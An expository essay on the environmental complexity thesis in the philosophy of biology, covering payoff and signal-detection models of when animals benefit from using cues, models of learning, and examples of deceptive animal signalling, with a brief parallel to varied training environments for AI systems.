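# Environmental complexity and the evolution of flexible behaviour, in animals and in AI systems

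## What the environmental complexity thesis says

The environmental complexity thesis is a claim in the philosophy of biology about why minds exist. Peter Godfrey-Smith put it forward in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. He argues that perception, memory and thought evolved because they let animals detect changes in their surroundings and respond to them. An organism can live by one fixed way of behaving if its surroundings never change in any way that matters to it, but one whose food moves from day to day may do better if it can find out where the food is and go there.

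If varied environments led animals to evolve flexible behaviour, varied training environments might also lead AI systems to develop agency, meaning flexible control of behaviour in pursuit of goals. A system can have agency to a greater or lesser degree. Developers can choose how varied the training environment is, from a single game to thousands of generated worlds or a large part of the text on the internet. How far the parallel with animals holds depends on what the thesis claims about them.

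Godfrey-Smith (1996) stated the thesis in the book's opening chapter, *Naturalism and teleology*: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." He distinguished this claim from theories of what minds are made of. Someone could explain how a brain holds a belief without explaining what beliefs are for. The psychologist Robin Dunbar pointed out in a review for Times Higher Education that the thesis fits several theories of how thinking works. The plausibility of the thesis depends on what "function", "cognition" and "complexity" mean.

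### Function, cognition, complexity

Anil Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* explains that Godfrey-Smith uses "function" to mean the effect that accounts for a thing's being there, usually because some process of selection favoured it. A heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The thesis is therefore a historical claim that ancestors with a little cognition coped better with varied surroundings than rivals without it, and left more descendants, though cognition may well have other uses today.

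The meaning of "cognition" is less clear. In a summary of the book, Godfrey-Smith listed a core set of capacities (perception, internal representation of the world, memory and decision making) that make complex patterns of behaviour possible. Seth objects that the book itself is less consistent. In one place cognition is a means of producing complex behaviour, in another it is perhaps an advanced device for keeping the body's condition stable, and elsewhere it is a "basic mental tool-kit". He worries that this usage blurs the line between what an organism does and the machinery inside it. He borrows an example from Herbert Simon, who imagined an ant crossing a beach by a single rule, turning right if there is a clump of sand on its left and left if there is one on its right. The ant is simple, but its path looks intricate because the beach is intricate. Very simple machinery can thus produce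 varied behaviour in varied surroundings, so the behaviour alone is not evidence of anything like thought.

Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, define cognition and behavioural flexibility separately. Cognition is the mechanisms an animal uses to acquire, process, store and act on information from its environment, a definition broad enough to include organisms without brains. They call behaviour flexible when experience can alter the rules that govern it throughout the animal's life. Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, applies the thesis to bacteria, using the proteins with which they detect and relay signals as a proxy for cognitive complexity.

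Godfrey-Smith uses "complexity" to mean heterogeneity, or "having a lot of different states or modes". Something is simple when it is the same throughout. Only some differences matter to a given organism, however. The philosopher Hugh Desmond, in *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity*, observes that variation in the amount of iron from place to place may matter a great deal to some microbes but probably does not affect which of two wolves does better, since both have a robust iron metabolism. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, make the same point in terms of action. They say complexity arises when the outcome of an action depends on the state of the environment. Environmental complexity is therefore variety in the states that affect how an organism should behave, so the same pond can be complex for one inhabitant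 and simple for another.

Seth finds a more exact version of the thesis in a law that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control systems, published in 1956. An organism has to keep certain essential variables, such as blood sugar, steady. Let D be the number of disturbances the environment can produce, R the number of responses the organism can make, and O the number of outcomes for the essential variables. Suppose that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so at most R disturbances can end in that outcome, and O cannot be smaller than D divided by R. If there are six disturbances, an organism with three responses will have at least two outcomes, and it would need six responses to reach the same safe outcome every time.

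Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Godfrey-Smith mentions it but gives it little weight. Seth suspects that he wanted to avoid treating all cognition as keeping a steady state, a description that fits poorly with behaviour such as dodging a rock slide. The inequality gives the number of responses an organism needs, but it doesn't explain how the organism picks the right one, which requires information.

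### Necessary, not sufficient

Seth stresses that, under the thesis, environmental complexity is necessary but not sufficient for cognition. Organisms can cope with a varied world in other ways. Turner and colleagues give the example of a poisonous animal, which has a defence against predators without ever detecting one, but must keep making poison even when no predator is near. Whether detection would serve the animal better depends on the benefits and drawbacks, which researchers work out with payoff models, not from the thesis alone.

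The thesis treats environmental complexity as a necessary condition for psychological mechanisms, not a sufficient one. Seth criticises another commentator, Shapiro, for suggesting that a complex enough environment is grounds for crediting its inhabitants with such mechanisms. Inferring agency in an AI system merely from the variety of its training would be the same mistake.

### Spencer and Dewey

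The idea predates its name. In *Spencer's version*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) credits Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) as the first person, as far as he knows, to make it central to a theory of the mind's place in nature. He is cautious about this because many historians consider Spencer unoriginal. Spencer was a largely self-taught Victorian who wrote on biology, psychology, ethics and politics, and whose great reputation collapsed soon after 1900. He believed that, by a universal law, things change from uniformity to organised variety. As the environment became more varied, organisms would become more varied inside, through "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations". Godfrey-Smith reads this as a theory in which the environment imprints its pattern on the organism.

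Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Dewey's version*, admits that the American pragmatist John Dewey is an odd figure to pair with Spencer. But Dewey wrote in *Experience and Nature* (1929) that "the world must actually be such as to generate ignorance and inquiry", and he took the existence of thinking as evidence that nature really is hazardous and irregular. He held that thought begins with a problem and ends by changing the situation that produced it.

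Godfrey-Smith illustrates the difference with a poisonous chemical. An organism might change its own body chemistry so that the chemical no longer harms it, which is Spencer's kind of accommodation. Or it might clear the chemical away, or spray something on it that changes its nature, which is the kind of intervention Dewey had in mind. Godfrey-Smith prefers Dewey's approach, and Seth agrees, but Seth doubts the example because a change in body chemistry could also count as a response to a problem.

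If organisms simply took on the pattern of their surroundings, a more varied environment would be nearly sufficient to produce a more complex organism. On Dewey's account, inner complexity appears only where it helps to solve a problem. Both men nevertheless explain the mind in terms of its environment. Godfrey-Smith later told Marshall, in the interview *philosophy of biology*, that the thesis had some merit but that he had been wrong to defend it in this externalist form, without giving full weight to feedback between organism and environment.

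### When cognition is worth having

Dewey also thought that the mixture of stable and unstable things in nature mattered. A wholly regular world would give an organism nothing to find out, and in a wholly irregular one, finding out would be impossible. Godfrey-Smith turned this into two conditions:

- The distant conditions that affect the organism's well-being must vary. "Distant" here means beyond direct detection, such as whether a predator is behind the rock.
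- The links between those distant conditions and what the organism can observe must be stable, so that a smell or a sound is a usable guide to the predator.

Cognition is useful only if the environment varies, and it can work only if there are stable links between what a system can detect and what it cannot. Turner and colleagues restate both conditions and apply them to the jellyfish *Copula sivickisi*, which hunts plankton by swimming toward the light they give off. The plankton move about, so the jellyfish could not rely on feeding in one fixed place, but the light reliably indicates where they are. The light is a cue, meaning something a system can detect that carries information about a state it cannot detect directly.

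Stability here includes timing. Desmond describes bryozoans, small colonial water animals that can grow defences when predators are around. If predator density changes faster than the defences can grow, the variation is noise for the bryozoan. Even a perfectly accurate cue doesn't help, because the danger has passed by the time the defences are ready.

Seth adds a further condition from Ashby, which distinguishes variation that threatens an organism from variation that is useful to it, such as a smell that grows stronger closer to food. An animal that met only threatening variation would have nothing to guide its behaviour. This condition overlaps with the requirement of stable cues, but it emphasises that organisms benefit from variation as well as being harmed by it.

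### Problems with "heterogeneity"

The biologist Daniel McShea (1996), in *Unpredictability! and the Function of Mind in Nature*, a commentary on the book, objected that unpredictability and complexity are different things. A tide passes through many heights in a day, all predictable years ahead, while a coin toss has only two outcomes but can't be predicted. The tide is more complex by Godfrey-Smith's definition, but a shore animal could cope with a perfectly regular tide using an internal clock, without perceiving the water.

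Dewey's two conditions only partly solve this problem. The tide satisfies both, because its height matters to the animal and has reliable signs. To exclude the clock, we would have to add a third condition, that the organism cannot know the state of things in advance and has to find it out at the time. Dewey's discussion of hazard and uncertainty suggests this condition, and adding it seems sensible. But it means that variety alone, in a habitat or in a set of training tasks, is a poor measure of how demanding an environment is.

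Desmond worries that if every trait is an adaptation to heterogeneity, citing heterogeneity explains little about any one of them. He collected traits that biologists have presented as adaptations to heterogeneous, variable, noisy or unpredictable environments, terms he treats as near-synonyms in this literature. His list includes cognition, brains, sex, movement, cooperation, cannibalism, multicellular bodies and the ability to keep a steady internal state. Contrasting these traits with adaptations to fixed conditions doesn't solve the problem, because a "fixed condition" is only a convenient summary of varying ones. A wolf adapted to "the mountains", for example, is adapted to a shifting pattern of altitude, vegetation, prey and competitors.

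Desmond's remedy is to specify the pattern of environmental variation: how often each state occurs, over what distances and times the environment changes, how reliable the cues are, and how badly an organism fares when it is suited to the wrong state. An explanation that includes these details is informative because it could turn out to be false. Desmond also sets aside cases in which a trait opens up a resource that its bearers had never used. For example, some bark beetles can overcome the defences of living trees by attacking in large numbers. He argues that this cooperation need not have arisen as a response to variation the beetles already faced.

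This remedy is compatible with the thesis, since Godfrey-Smith's own models specify frequencies and cues, but it makes the thesis less general. The claim that complexity explains cognition becomes a set of narrower claims, each about a particular kind of variation and a particular ability, and only some of them may be true.

### Grades of control

The philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguished several grades of these abilities in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), and an animal facing a predator can illustrate each. A detection system produces a specific response to a specific cue, as when the animal bolts at any passing shadow. Robust tracking combines several cues, such as shadow, smell and sound, to follow the predator's presence, so that no single misleading cue decides the response. A decoupled representation is an inner state that tracks the predator but whose function is not to control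 one particular behaviour, so the animal can use it to flee, hide, warn its young or feed somewhere else.

### Terms from machine learning

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the outputs improve by some measure. The training distribution is the range of examples or situations used in training, and how often each occurs. It plays roughly the same part for an AI system that the ancestral environment plays for an animal.

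Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training lowers the average penalty. Because the text is already written, the network's predictions have no effect on what comes next.

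In reinforcement learning, the network's actions change its environment, and a numerical score called the reward measures how well things went. The network's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the policy yields more total reward. Animals do something comparable in instrumental learning, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. The animal repeats actions that turned out well and drops those that did not. He requires a lasting change in the animal's dispositions, so pulling back from a shock does not qualify. He separates instrumental learning from classical conditioning, which is learning which events go together, as when Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. Classical conditioning appears in nearly every major group of animals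 with a left and a right side, while reports of instrumental learning are patchier. Bees and crabs show it, but the surveys he uses record none in the much-studied nematode worm. He thinks learning from reward probably evolved several times.

The term "function" can also be applied to networks, with some care. If a feature of a network persists because it raised reward or lowered the prediction penalty, that effect helps explain why the feature is there. Training does not usually select from a population, as natural selection does, but the definition requires only an effect that explains the trait's presence.

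Generalisation is success on inputs that were absent from training. A network may generalise to new examples from the training distribution and still fail outside it. For example, a developer might train a simulated robot to reach a door that is always on the left. Turning left and looking for the door both earn full reward, so training scores cannot show which policy the robot has learned. The developer can find out by moving the door.

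## When responding to the environment beats ignoring it

An animal in a varied environment can have reliable signs of what matters there and still do better by ignoring them. Sense organs use energy (a blowfly's retina takes 8% of the insect's supply, as Turner and colleagues note), and an animal that acts on what it senses will sometimes act wrongly. A permanent defence such as poison avoids both problems but is itself a constant burden. Simple mathematical models of the two strategies give a condition under which detection is better.

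### Fleeing or staying

In *Adaptive plasticity*, a chapter of the book that introduced the thesis, Godfrey-Smith (1996) considered an organism with imperfect information about which of several possible states its environment is in. The right behaviour for one state is wrong for another. He asked when the organism should act on that information, and when it should always do the same thing, "come what may".

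The simplest case has two states and two actions. A predator is nearby with probability p, and the prey animal either flees or stays. Turner and colleagues' main example is the escape response of the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*. They give each of the four outcomes a payoff in expected lifetime fitness. The table uses the values from one of their illustrations, in which p = 0.25.

| | Predator present (p = 0.25) | Predator absent (1 − p = 0.75) |
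|---|---|---|
| **Animal flees** | Hit: v_h = 40 | False alarm: v_f = 0.33 |
| **Animal stays** | Miss: v_m = 0 | Correct rejection: v_c = 7 |

An animal that always flees earns 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 0.33, or about 10.2, while one that always stays earns 5.25. Always fleeing is therefore the better fixed behaviour, and an animal that uses cues has to earn more than it does. For a jellyfish, always fleeing would mean swimming briskly all the time.

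The cue-user and the animal that always flees differ only on the occasions when the cue-user stays. If there is no predator, staying gains it v_c − v_f, the energy it would have wasted. If there is one, staying loses it v_h − v_m. Call the share of safe occasions on which it flees its false-alarm rate, and the share of dangerous occasions on which it stays its miss rate. If the cue costs nothing, using it pays when

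(v_c − v_f)(1 − false-alarm rate)(1 − p) > (v_h − v_m)(miss rate)p

With the payoffs in the table, an animal that never raised a false alarm would gain 6.67 × 0.75, or about 5, and one that missed every predator would lose 40 × 0.25 = 10. Suppose the cue is right 60% of the time in both states. The animal then gains 0.6 × 5 = 3 and loses 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it should ignore the cue, even though the cue is free and informative. If the cue is right 70% of the time, the animal gains 3.5 and loses 3, so the cue is just worth using.

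Godfrey-Smith made a similar simplification in *Adaptive plasticity*, where he took the reliability of the cue as fixed and counted no losses except those from wrong decisions. In the next chapter, *The signal detection model* (1996), he dropped both assumptions, letting organisms shape the reliability of the cues they used and counting losses from the machinery of flexible behaviour itself. His question changed from whether to use a given cue to which available cue would guide behaviour best. He answered it with signal detection theory, a branch of statistical decision theory that deals with telling a signal from noise. Turner and colleagues use the same theory but also let the sense organ evolve.

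### Discrimination and bias

In the model by Turner and colleagues, the prey animal senses something that varies in intensity, such as touch. When no predator is near, the intensity follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When a predator is near, the curve has the same shape but is centred on y. The two curves overlap, so the strength of a touch doesn't reliably show whether a predator is near. The larger y is, the less the curves overlap. They call y the animal's discrimination, and it measures the quality of the sensor.

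The animal flees when the intensity exceeds some threshold. A threshold halfway between the centres of the two curves, at y/2, produces false alarms and misses at equal rates. Bias, written x, is the distance of the actual threshold above that midpoint. An animal with a negative x flees at weak signs of danger, so it raises more false alarms and misses fewer predators. A positive x has the opposite effect. Bias exchanges one kind of error for the other, while better discrimination can reduce both. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

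- the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(x + y/2);
- the miss rate is Φ(x − y/2).

The sensor costs k for each unit of discrimination, whatever happens to the animal. A rare cue-user will spread through a population of animals that always flee when

(v_c − v_f)(1 − false-alarm rate)(1 − p) − (v_h − v_m)(miss rate)p > ky

The first product is what the cue-user gains by staying put when it is safe. It depends on how much the animal loses by fleeing unnecessarily, how often it recognises safety and how often it is safe. The second product is what the cue-user loses to predators it fails to notice, a loss that an animal avoids by always fleeing. Using the cue is better than always fleeing only if the first product exceeds the second by more than ky, which is what the animal loses by having the sensor.

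Now take the payoffs in the table, with k = 1 and a sensor of quality y = 2. The sensor then costs 2, and whether it is worth having depends on the bias:

| Bias | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Advantage before sensor cost | Does cue use spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −0.5 (quick to flee) | 31% | 7% | 2.8 | Yes |
| x = 0 (no bias) | 16% | 16% | 2.6 | Yes |
| x = +0.5 (slow to flee) | 7% | 31% | 1.6 | No |

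Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful a cue is. The animal that is quick to flee is wrong on about 25% of occasions, compared with about 13% for the animal that is slow to flee. But most of the quick animal's mistakes are false alarms, which do little harm, so cue use spreads among animals that are quick to flee but not among those that are slow.

A suitable bias can also make up for a poor sensor. If y is only 1.2, an unbiased animal has an advantage of about 0.9, less than the 1.2 it loses by having the sensor. With a bias of −0.6, it raises a false alarm on half of all safe occasions, but its advantage rises to about 1.35 and cue use spreads. Turner and colleagues consider this important for the origin of cognition, because the first sensors to arise by mutation were presumably bad and earlier theory had treated unreliable sensors as a serious obstacle. In their model, bad sensors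 are less of an obstacle than that theory implied if a mutant also happens to have a suitable bias.

### A measure of complexity

Turner and colleagues define environmental complexity as the ratio of the two error costs:

γ = (v_c − v_f)(1 − p) / (v_h − v_m)p

In the example, γ is 5/10, or 0.5. It lies between 0 and 1 as long as always fleeing is the better fixed behaviour. When γ is close to 1, unnecessary escapes harm the animal nearly as much over its lifetime as unnoticed predators would. When γ is close to 0, only predators matter much, and Turner and colleagues call the environment regular. Dividing the condition by (v_h − v_m)p leaves only γ and a rescaled sensor cost, which together determine which combinations of sensor and bias can spread. Raising γ widens the range of these combinations, and to that extent the model supports the environmental complexity thesis.

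However, γ differs from complexity in Godfrey-Smith's sense, which is heterogeneity. Suppose that predators become more common, so that one is present half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The environment is now as heterogeneous as it can be with two states, but γ falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, because fleeing is the right response much more often. With the other values unchanged, no sensor would be worth having, whatever its quality and whatever the bias. γ reaches 1 when predators are present about one time in seven, because always fleeing and always staying are then equally good. Detection is therefore most valuable where no fixed behaviour has a clear advantage, which need not be where the environment varies most.

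### How regularity can improve cognition or end it

Complete complexity (γ = 1) must be rare in nature, because one mistake usually matters more than another. Turner and colleagues conclude that moderate regularity doesn't prevent cognition from evolving, but it limits which mutants can start the process. Where predators are deadly, for instance, a mutant that responds to cues can start it only if it is quick to flee.

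After cue use has spread, selection improves both the sensor and the bias. A better sensor can reduce both kinds of error, so selection favours higher sensor quality when either kind is more harmful. The favoured bias depends on the difference in harm between the two kinds. In the worked example, evolution would settle at a sensor quality of about 2.8 and a bias of about −0.24.

A very dangerous predator therefore makes errors more harmful, which favours a better sensor, and makes misses much worse than false alarms, which favours fleeing at slight signs of danger. This may explain why some animals have fine senses yet seem to disregard much of what they detect. Turner and colleagues cite mosquitoes that specialise in biting people. These mosquitoes reliably detect human odour and have a stronger tendency to attack when they smell it than mosquitoes that feed on many hosts. The model fits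 if human populations became an especially accessible and valuable source of food for the mosquitoes' ancestors. However, the example was chosen to suit the model, so it does not test it.

A regular environment can favour better cognition, but it also makes it harder for cognition to evolve in the first place. Turner and colleagues resolve this apparent contradiction by looking at how good an animal's cognition already is when its environment changes. In their example, p is 0.25, v_h is 70, v_c is 10, v_f is 0 and k is 0.15. An animal that fails to notice a predator has a payoff of 35 at first, but this falls to 0 when the predators become deadlier. The change doesn't affect animals that always flee, since they never miss a predator.

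The same environmental change can eliminate cognition in one lineage and improve it in another, depending on how good their sensors are. Suppose two unbiased populations in that environment use the cue, one with a sensor of quality 0.5 and the other with a sensor of quality 2. Before the change, both do better than animals that always flee. Afterwards, the population with the poor sensor does worse than those animals by about 2.5, even before subtracting the burden of the sensor, and mutants that ignore the cue will replace it. The population with the better sensor still has an advantage of about 3.5 before subtracting a sensor burden of 0.3, so it survives. Selection now favours a slightly better sensor than before (about 5.2 instead of 5.0) and a stronger bias toward fleeing.

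This result qualifies the thesis considerably, because if an environment's effect depends on what an animal can already do, the environment alone cannot explain how elaborate the animal's cognition is. Turner and colleagues suggest that cognition becomes harder to lose as it improves, which gives later changes more chances to add to it. In their example, though, cognition is lost only if mutants that ignore the cue are present. Without these competitors, the population with the poor sensor might have had time to evolve a more suitable bias.

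### How many responses, and how much information

The model has only two states, so it cannot show what happens as the number of states grows. Ashby's law of requisite variety covers that case by setting the minimum number of responses an organism needs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby derived the law from a game in which player R stands for the organism and player D for the disturbances in its environment. D picks a row of a table, R sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome.

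In Ashby's basic game, R always knows D's move, which corresponds to having a perfect and free cue. Ashby also proved an information-theoretic version of the law, which implies that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. The prey animal in the two-state model has both responses it needs, fleeing and staying, but it still makes mistakes because its sensor doesn't always indicate which one to use.

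Ashby contrasted the tortoise with the fencer. The tortoise's shell protects it against many kinds of blows and bites, so it doesn't have to know which kind is coming. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely and parry each attack. In the two-state model, the animal that always flees is more like the tortoise, and the cue-user is more like the fencer. Ashby thought that higher organisms mostly use the fencer's method and developed nervous systems for this purpose, which is close to Godfrey-Smith's thesis.

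The law can also take account of the shell. The basic minimum of D/R outcomes, for D disturbances and R responses, holds only if no response gives the same result for two disturbances. Ashby relaxed this condition by letting k disturbances share a result (k here is not the sensor cost), which lowers the minimum to D/(kR). For example, if a shell makes six disturbances equivalent in groups of three, the organism may need only two responses instead of six.

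A reference page on cybernetics, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, objects that a bacterium copes with many dangers and opportunities using only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. This is normally enough to bring it to food and away from poison. Ashby's relaxed version of the law partly answers this objection, because one action can be the right response to many different states. Still, the example shows that counting the states of an environment may greatly overestimate how many responses an organism needs. Similarly, the bacterial study *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* notes that the number of signalling proteins is not always a reliable guide to how complex the behaviour is.

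Ashby emphasised that his law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a theorem about how entries can be arranged in a table, so no observation could refute it, and it cannot establish whether evolution will supply the responses that an organism lacks. Simulations provide limited evidence on that question. Seth describes simulations in which Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau placed agents in grid worlds where resources were spread evenly, randomly or in waves. They measured variety as entropy, which increases with the number of possibilities and with how evenly they occur. The variety of the well-adapted agents' responses approached that of their environment, while differences between agents disappeared. The agents therefore shared one set of rules that matched responses to conditions, and their varied behaviour was not random.

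### When learning beats innate responses

Animals can match their behaviour to their surroundings without learning. A prey animal may be born with a tendency to flee from a certain shape, and this response is flexible in that it appears only when the shape does. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, asked when selection would favour learned responses over innate ones. Most earlier models had compared learners with animals that could perform only one fixed action. They considered this an unlikely starting point because learning more likely evolved in animals that already had innate responses to several things.

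Dridi and Lehmann model an animal that meets stimuli, such as a predator or a kind of food, each of which has a correct response. The animal has m slots in memory. Each slot either holds an innate response, which is always correct, or is free for learning. The animal learns about a stimulus when it meets it and forgets it if it doesn't meet it again for a while. They define environmental complexity as N, the number of different stimuli. At any time, the animal deals with only a block of b stimuli, as it might at one feeding site, and at each step a new block replaces the old one with probability s.

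Suppose that every animal uses all its slots for innate responses, and a mutant appears that leaves one slot free. The mutant can remember only the stimulus it met on the previous step. The probability that it meets the same stimulus again is

P = s/N + (1 − s)/b

The mutant has m − 1 innate responses, so there are N − m + 1 stimuli for which it could use the free slot. Let L be the amount by which a learned response beats a random one, and C the amount by which a correct innate response beats a random one. The mutant spreads when

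P × (N − m + 1) × L > C

Increasing the number of stimuli favours learning, because an innate response covers only one stimulus, while a free memory slot can be reused for any of them. Dridi and Lehmann use payoffs of 10 for a correct response and 1 for a random one. If a learned response earns 5.5, then L is 4.5 and C is 9. With 20 memory slots, blocks of 10 stimuli and a new block on half of all steps, the left side of the condition is about 5.9 when the environment has 40 stimuli, and learning does not spread. With 400 stimuli, it is about 88 and learning spreads easily.

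But if the animal faces all 400 stimuli at once, b equals N and P is only 1/400. The left side drops to about 4.3, so learning fails again. It would fail for any N, because (N − m + 1)/N is never more than 1 and a learned response is never better than a correct innate one. Learning also fails if the block changes on every step. For learning to succeed, there must be many stimuli, and the animal must meet the same one again before it forgets what to do. This is another form of Dewey's idea that thought needs a mixture of change and stability. In the model, animals devote most memory to learning when the environment as a whole is complex, blocks last a long time and each block contains a moderate number of stimuli.

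Earlier researchers generally agreed that learning evolves only if the environment differs between generations, so that what suited the parents no longer suits the offspring. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, every generation faces the same set of stimuli, but learning can still spread because the animal cannot store innate responses to all of them. The result also depends on all stimuli being equally common in the long run. If a few stimuli made up most of an animal's encounters, a few innate responses would cover most of them, and storage left free for learned responses would be less useful.

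When learning is very efficient, the best animal in the model may have no innate responses, though Dridi and Lehmann concede that such blank slates arguably do not exist in nature. They infer that something must keep learning from becoming so efficient. They also predict, in ways biologists could check, that species that range widely, perceive fine detail or live long should meet more distinct stimuli and so should be better at learning.

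### Structure worth predicting

Dridi and Lehmann use "predictable" to mean that the same stimuli come back soon. In *Information theory, predictability, and the emergence of complex life*, Seoane and Solé (2017) studied how organisms predict longer patterns. Their organisms are machines that guess the next digits in a string of zeros and ones. Each guess has a cost and each correct guess earns a reward, so a machine survives if its share of correct guesses is greater than the ratio of cost to reward. A simple machine always guesses the more common digit. A more complex one stores a longer sequence that suits its environment and restarts the sequence after a wrong guess.

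The environment is a finite random string, which the machine enters at random points. In a short string, some sequences occur more often than others, and a machine can use this to guess better. As the string gets longer, short sequences become about equally common first, while longer ones still occur unevenly. Seoane and Solé showed that if each guess uses up more than half the reward for a correct one, there are always environments in which simple machines die out and more complex ones survive. But as the string grows without limit, sequences of every length become equally common, and a complex machine guesses no better than a simple one.

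They also made the machines compete for 100 places. Simple machines took over the shortest strings, although complex machines guessed more accurately there. A complex machine needed more reward before it could reproduce, and its extra accuracy did not make up for this. Complex machines did best in intermediate environments, which were too irregular for simple machines but still had patterns to find. Making the environment less predictable therefore helped complex machines only up to a point. The model equates environmental complexity with unpredictability, which McShea objected to in Godfrey-Smith's account.

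### What the models leave out

Turner and colleagues compare detecting danger with always fleeing. Bergstrom, Donaldson-Matasci and Lachmann (2013), in *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough*, discuss a third option, bet-hedging, in which a lineage produces a random mixture of types so that some will suit whatever conditions arise. When cues are partly reliable, the best strategy may combine bet-hedging with responding to cues. Mixing matters when the same event can mislead a whole generation, because a lineage dies out if all its members make the same fatal mistake in one year, however well it did on average before. The two-state condition compares average payoffs, which is reasonable if animals encounter predators and make mistakes independently of one another.

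The two-state model also considers only a single task. Real sense organs serve several tasks, and a change that helps with one may hinder another. Forward-facing eyes, for example, may help an animal find food but narrow the area in which it can spot predators. Turner and colleagues argue that their equations can describe total value across many tasks, but they leave out such conflicts. They also leave out learning, how animals combine several cues, and changes in an animal's internal state, such as exhaustion after repeated escapes.

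In the model, predators do nothing to hide, and other animals do nothing to make themselves easier to detect. In nature, an animal's cues often come from other animals that evolve in response to it. Some paper wasps, for instance, have distinctive faces that let their nestmates recognise them. Payoffs can also depend on other animals. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to analyse fights in which an animal's best move depends on what its opponents do. The philosopher Elliott Sober cited that paper in his assessment of the thesis, along with work by Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey on social life as a source of primate intelligence. In such cases a fixed table can't represent the payoffs, because they change as the other animals evolve.

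The title of Sober (1997), *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?*, is a question about history, which a payoff condition cannot settle. We can use the condition to work out which animals would leave more descendants if the right mutants appeared and the payoffs had the stated values. To show that cognition evolved to cope with environmental complexity, biologists would need evidence about the ancestors of living animals and the environments those ancestors lived in. *Aglantha* illustrates the model but does not provide measured payoffs.

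The models also fix the environment in advance. Dridi and Lehmann point out that an animal can often choose which stimuli it deals with. A specialist that eats only a few kinds of food has fewer stimuli to deal with, so it gains less from learning.

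## Control by a single cue, in animals and in neural networks

A cockroach runs when it feels a gust of air, without needing to know what caused it. The gust often comes from something about to hit the cockroach, such as a striking toad or a swung magazine, so running is usually the right response. Sterelny uses the cockroach as an example of a detection system, the simplest of his grades of control, in which one cue triggers one response.

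Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) that detection systems this simple take few resources to build and run. The cockroach doesn't need to remember earlier gusts, weigh one cue against another or choose among responses. In the model by Turner and colleagues, a sensor that takes few resources can be worth having even if its advantage is small.

Detection systems succeed in what Sterelny calls transparent environments, where cues correspond simply and reliably to things that matter to the animal, such as food or danger. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, gives the example of ants that carry their dead out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which forms as a corpse decays. The acid alone is a sufficient cue as long as little else in the nest smells of it. Browne considers such systems remarkably effective in stable and predictable surroundings, but brittle,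 because one false cue is enough to trigger the response.

False cues are more common in translucent environments, where cues relate in complex ways to what matters to an animal, and in hostile ones, where other organisms benefit from misleading it. Even there, an animal may go on relying on a single cue. Spurrett stresses that Sterelny predicts selection for more discriminating control only if its benefits outweigh its disadvantages and the means are available. Reed warblers had the means, and they check several features of an egg before rejecting it as a cuckoo's.

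### Copied signals

Many male fireflies find mates by flashing as they fly and approaching a female that answers. Predatory females of the genus *Photuris* answer males of other species and eat those they can catch. In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works in a forest in central Mexico, where *Photuris lugubris* hunts males of *Photinus palaciosi*. In 83 of their 92 observations of hunting females, the female and a male exchanged signals at least once. Females that exchanged more signals also had more males come within 5 cm, the usual attack distance (r = 0.65). Part of this correlation may reflect the number of males nearby, which was also related to how many approached.

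Only 9 of the 92 observations ended in a capture. The males often hovered less than a metre away, exchanging signals for several minutes without coming closer, whereas they approached females of their own species directly. Some dropped out of reach when an attack was imminent. The females were unmarked, so the same animals probably appear more than once in the data. Still, the low capture rate agrees with most of the few earlier measurements. One earlier field study of another *Photuris* species found capture rates of 4%, 9%, 20% and 54% for four kinds of prey.

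A male that ignored every answering flash would be safe from these predators but would have little chance of mating. He may therefore do better to keep using an unreliable cue, as in the payoff models in the previous section. Selection can still change how males use the cue, for example by favouring a more cautious approach. It also acts on the predators, but as Maquitico and colleagues point out, a mimic needs to reproduce only the parts of a signal that the receiver uses to assess it.

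Ants recognise nestmates largely by a blend of waxy hydrocarbons on the body surface, and they attack insects that carry a different blend. Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22*, studied three rove beetles that live with the velvety tree ant in Southern California. One of them, *Platyusa*, makes its own approximate copy of the ants' blend. Carbon isotopes in its hydrocarbons differed from those in the ants', and beetles raised without ants, on dead fruit flies, still had a similar blend. *Platyusa* lives mostly at nest entrances and along trails.

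Another of the beetles, *Sceptobius*, has stopped producing its own hydrocarbons. It climbs onto ants and grooms them, which transfers their hydrocarbons to its body. Its blend is as close to the colony's average as a typical worker's. *Sceptobius* lives in the nest, where workers feed it mouth to mouth and it eats eggs and larvae. The ants' blend varies between colonies and changes over time, but the beetle can match it because it takes its scent from the ants. The hydrocarbons also keep the beetle from drying out, so it can no longer live without ants.

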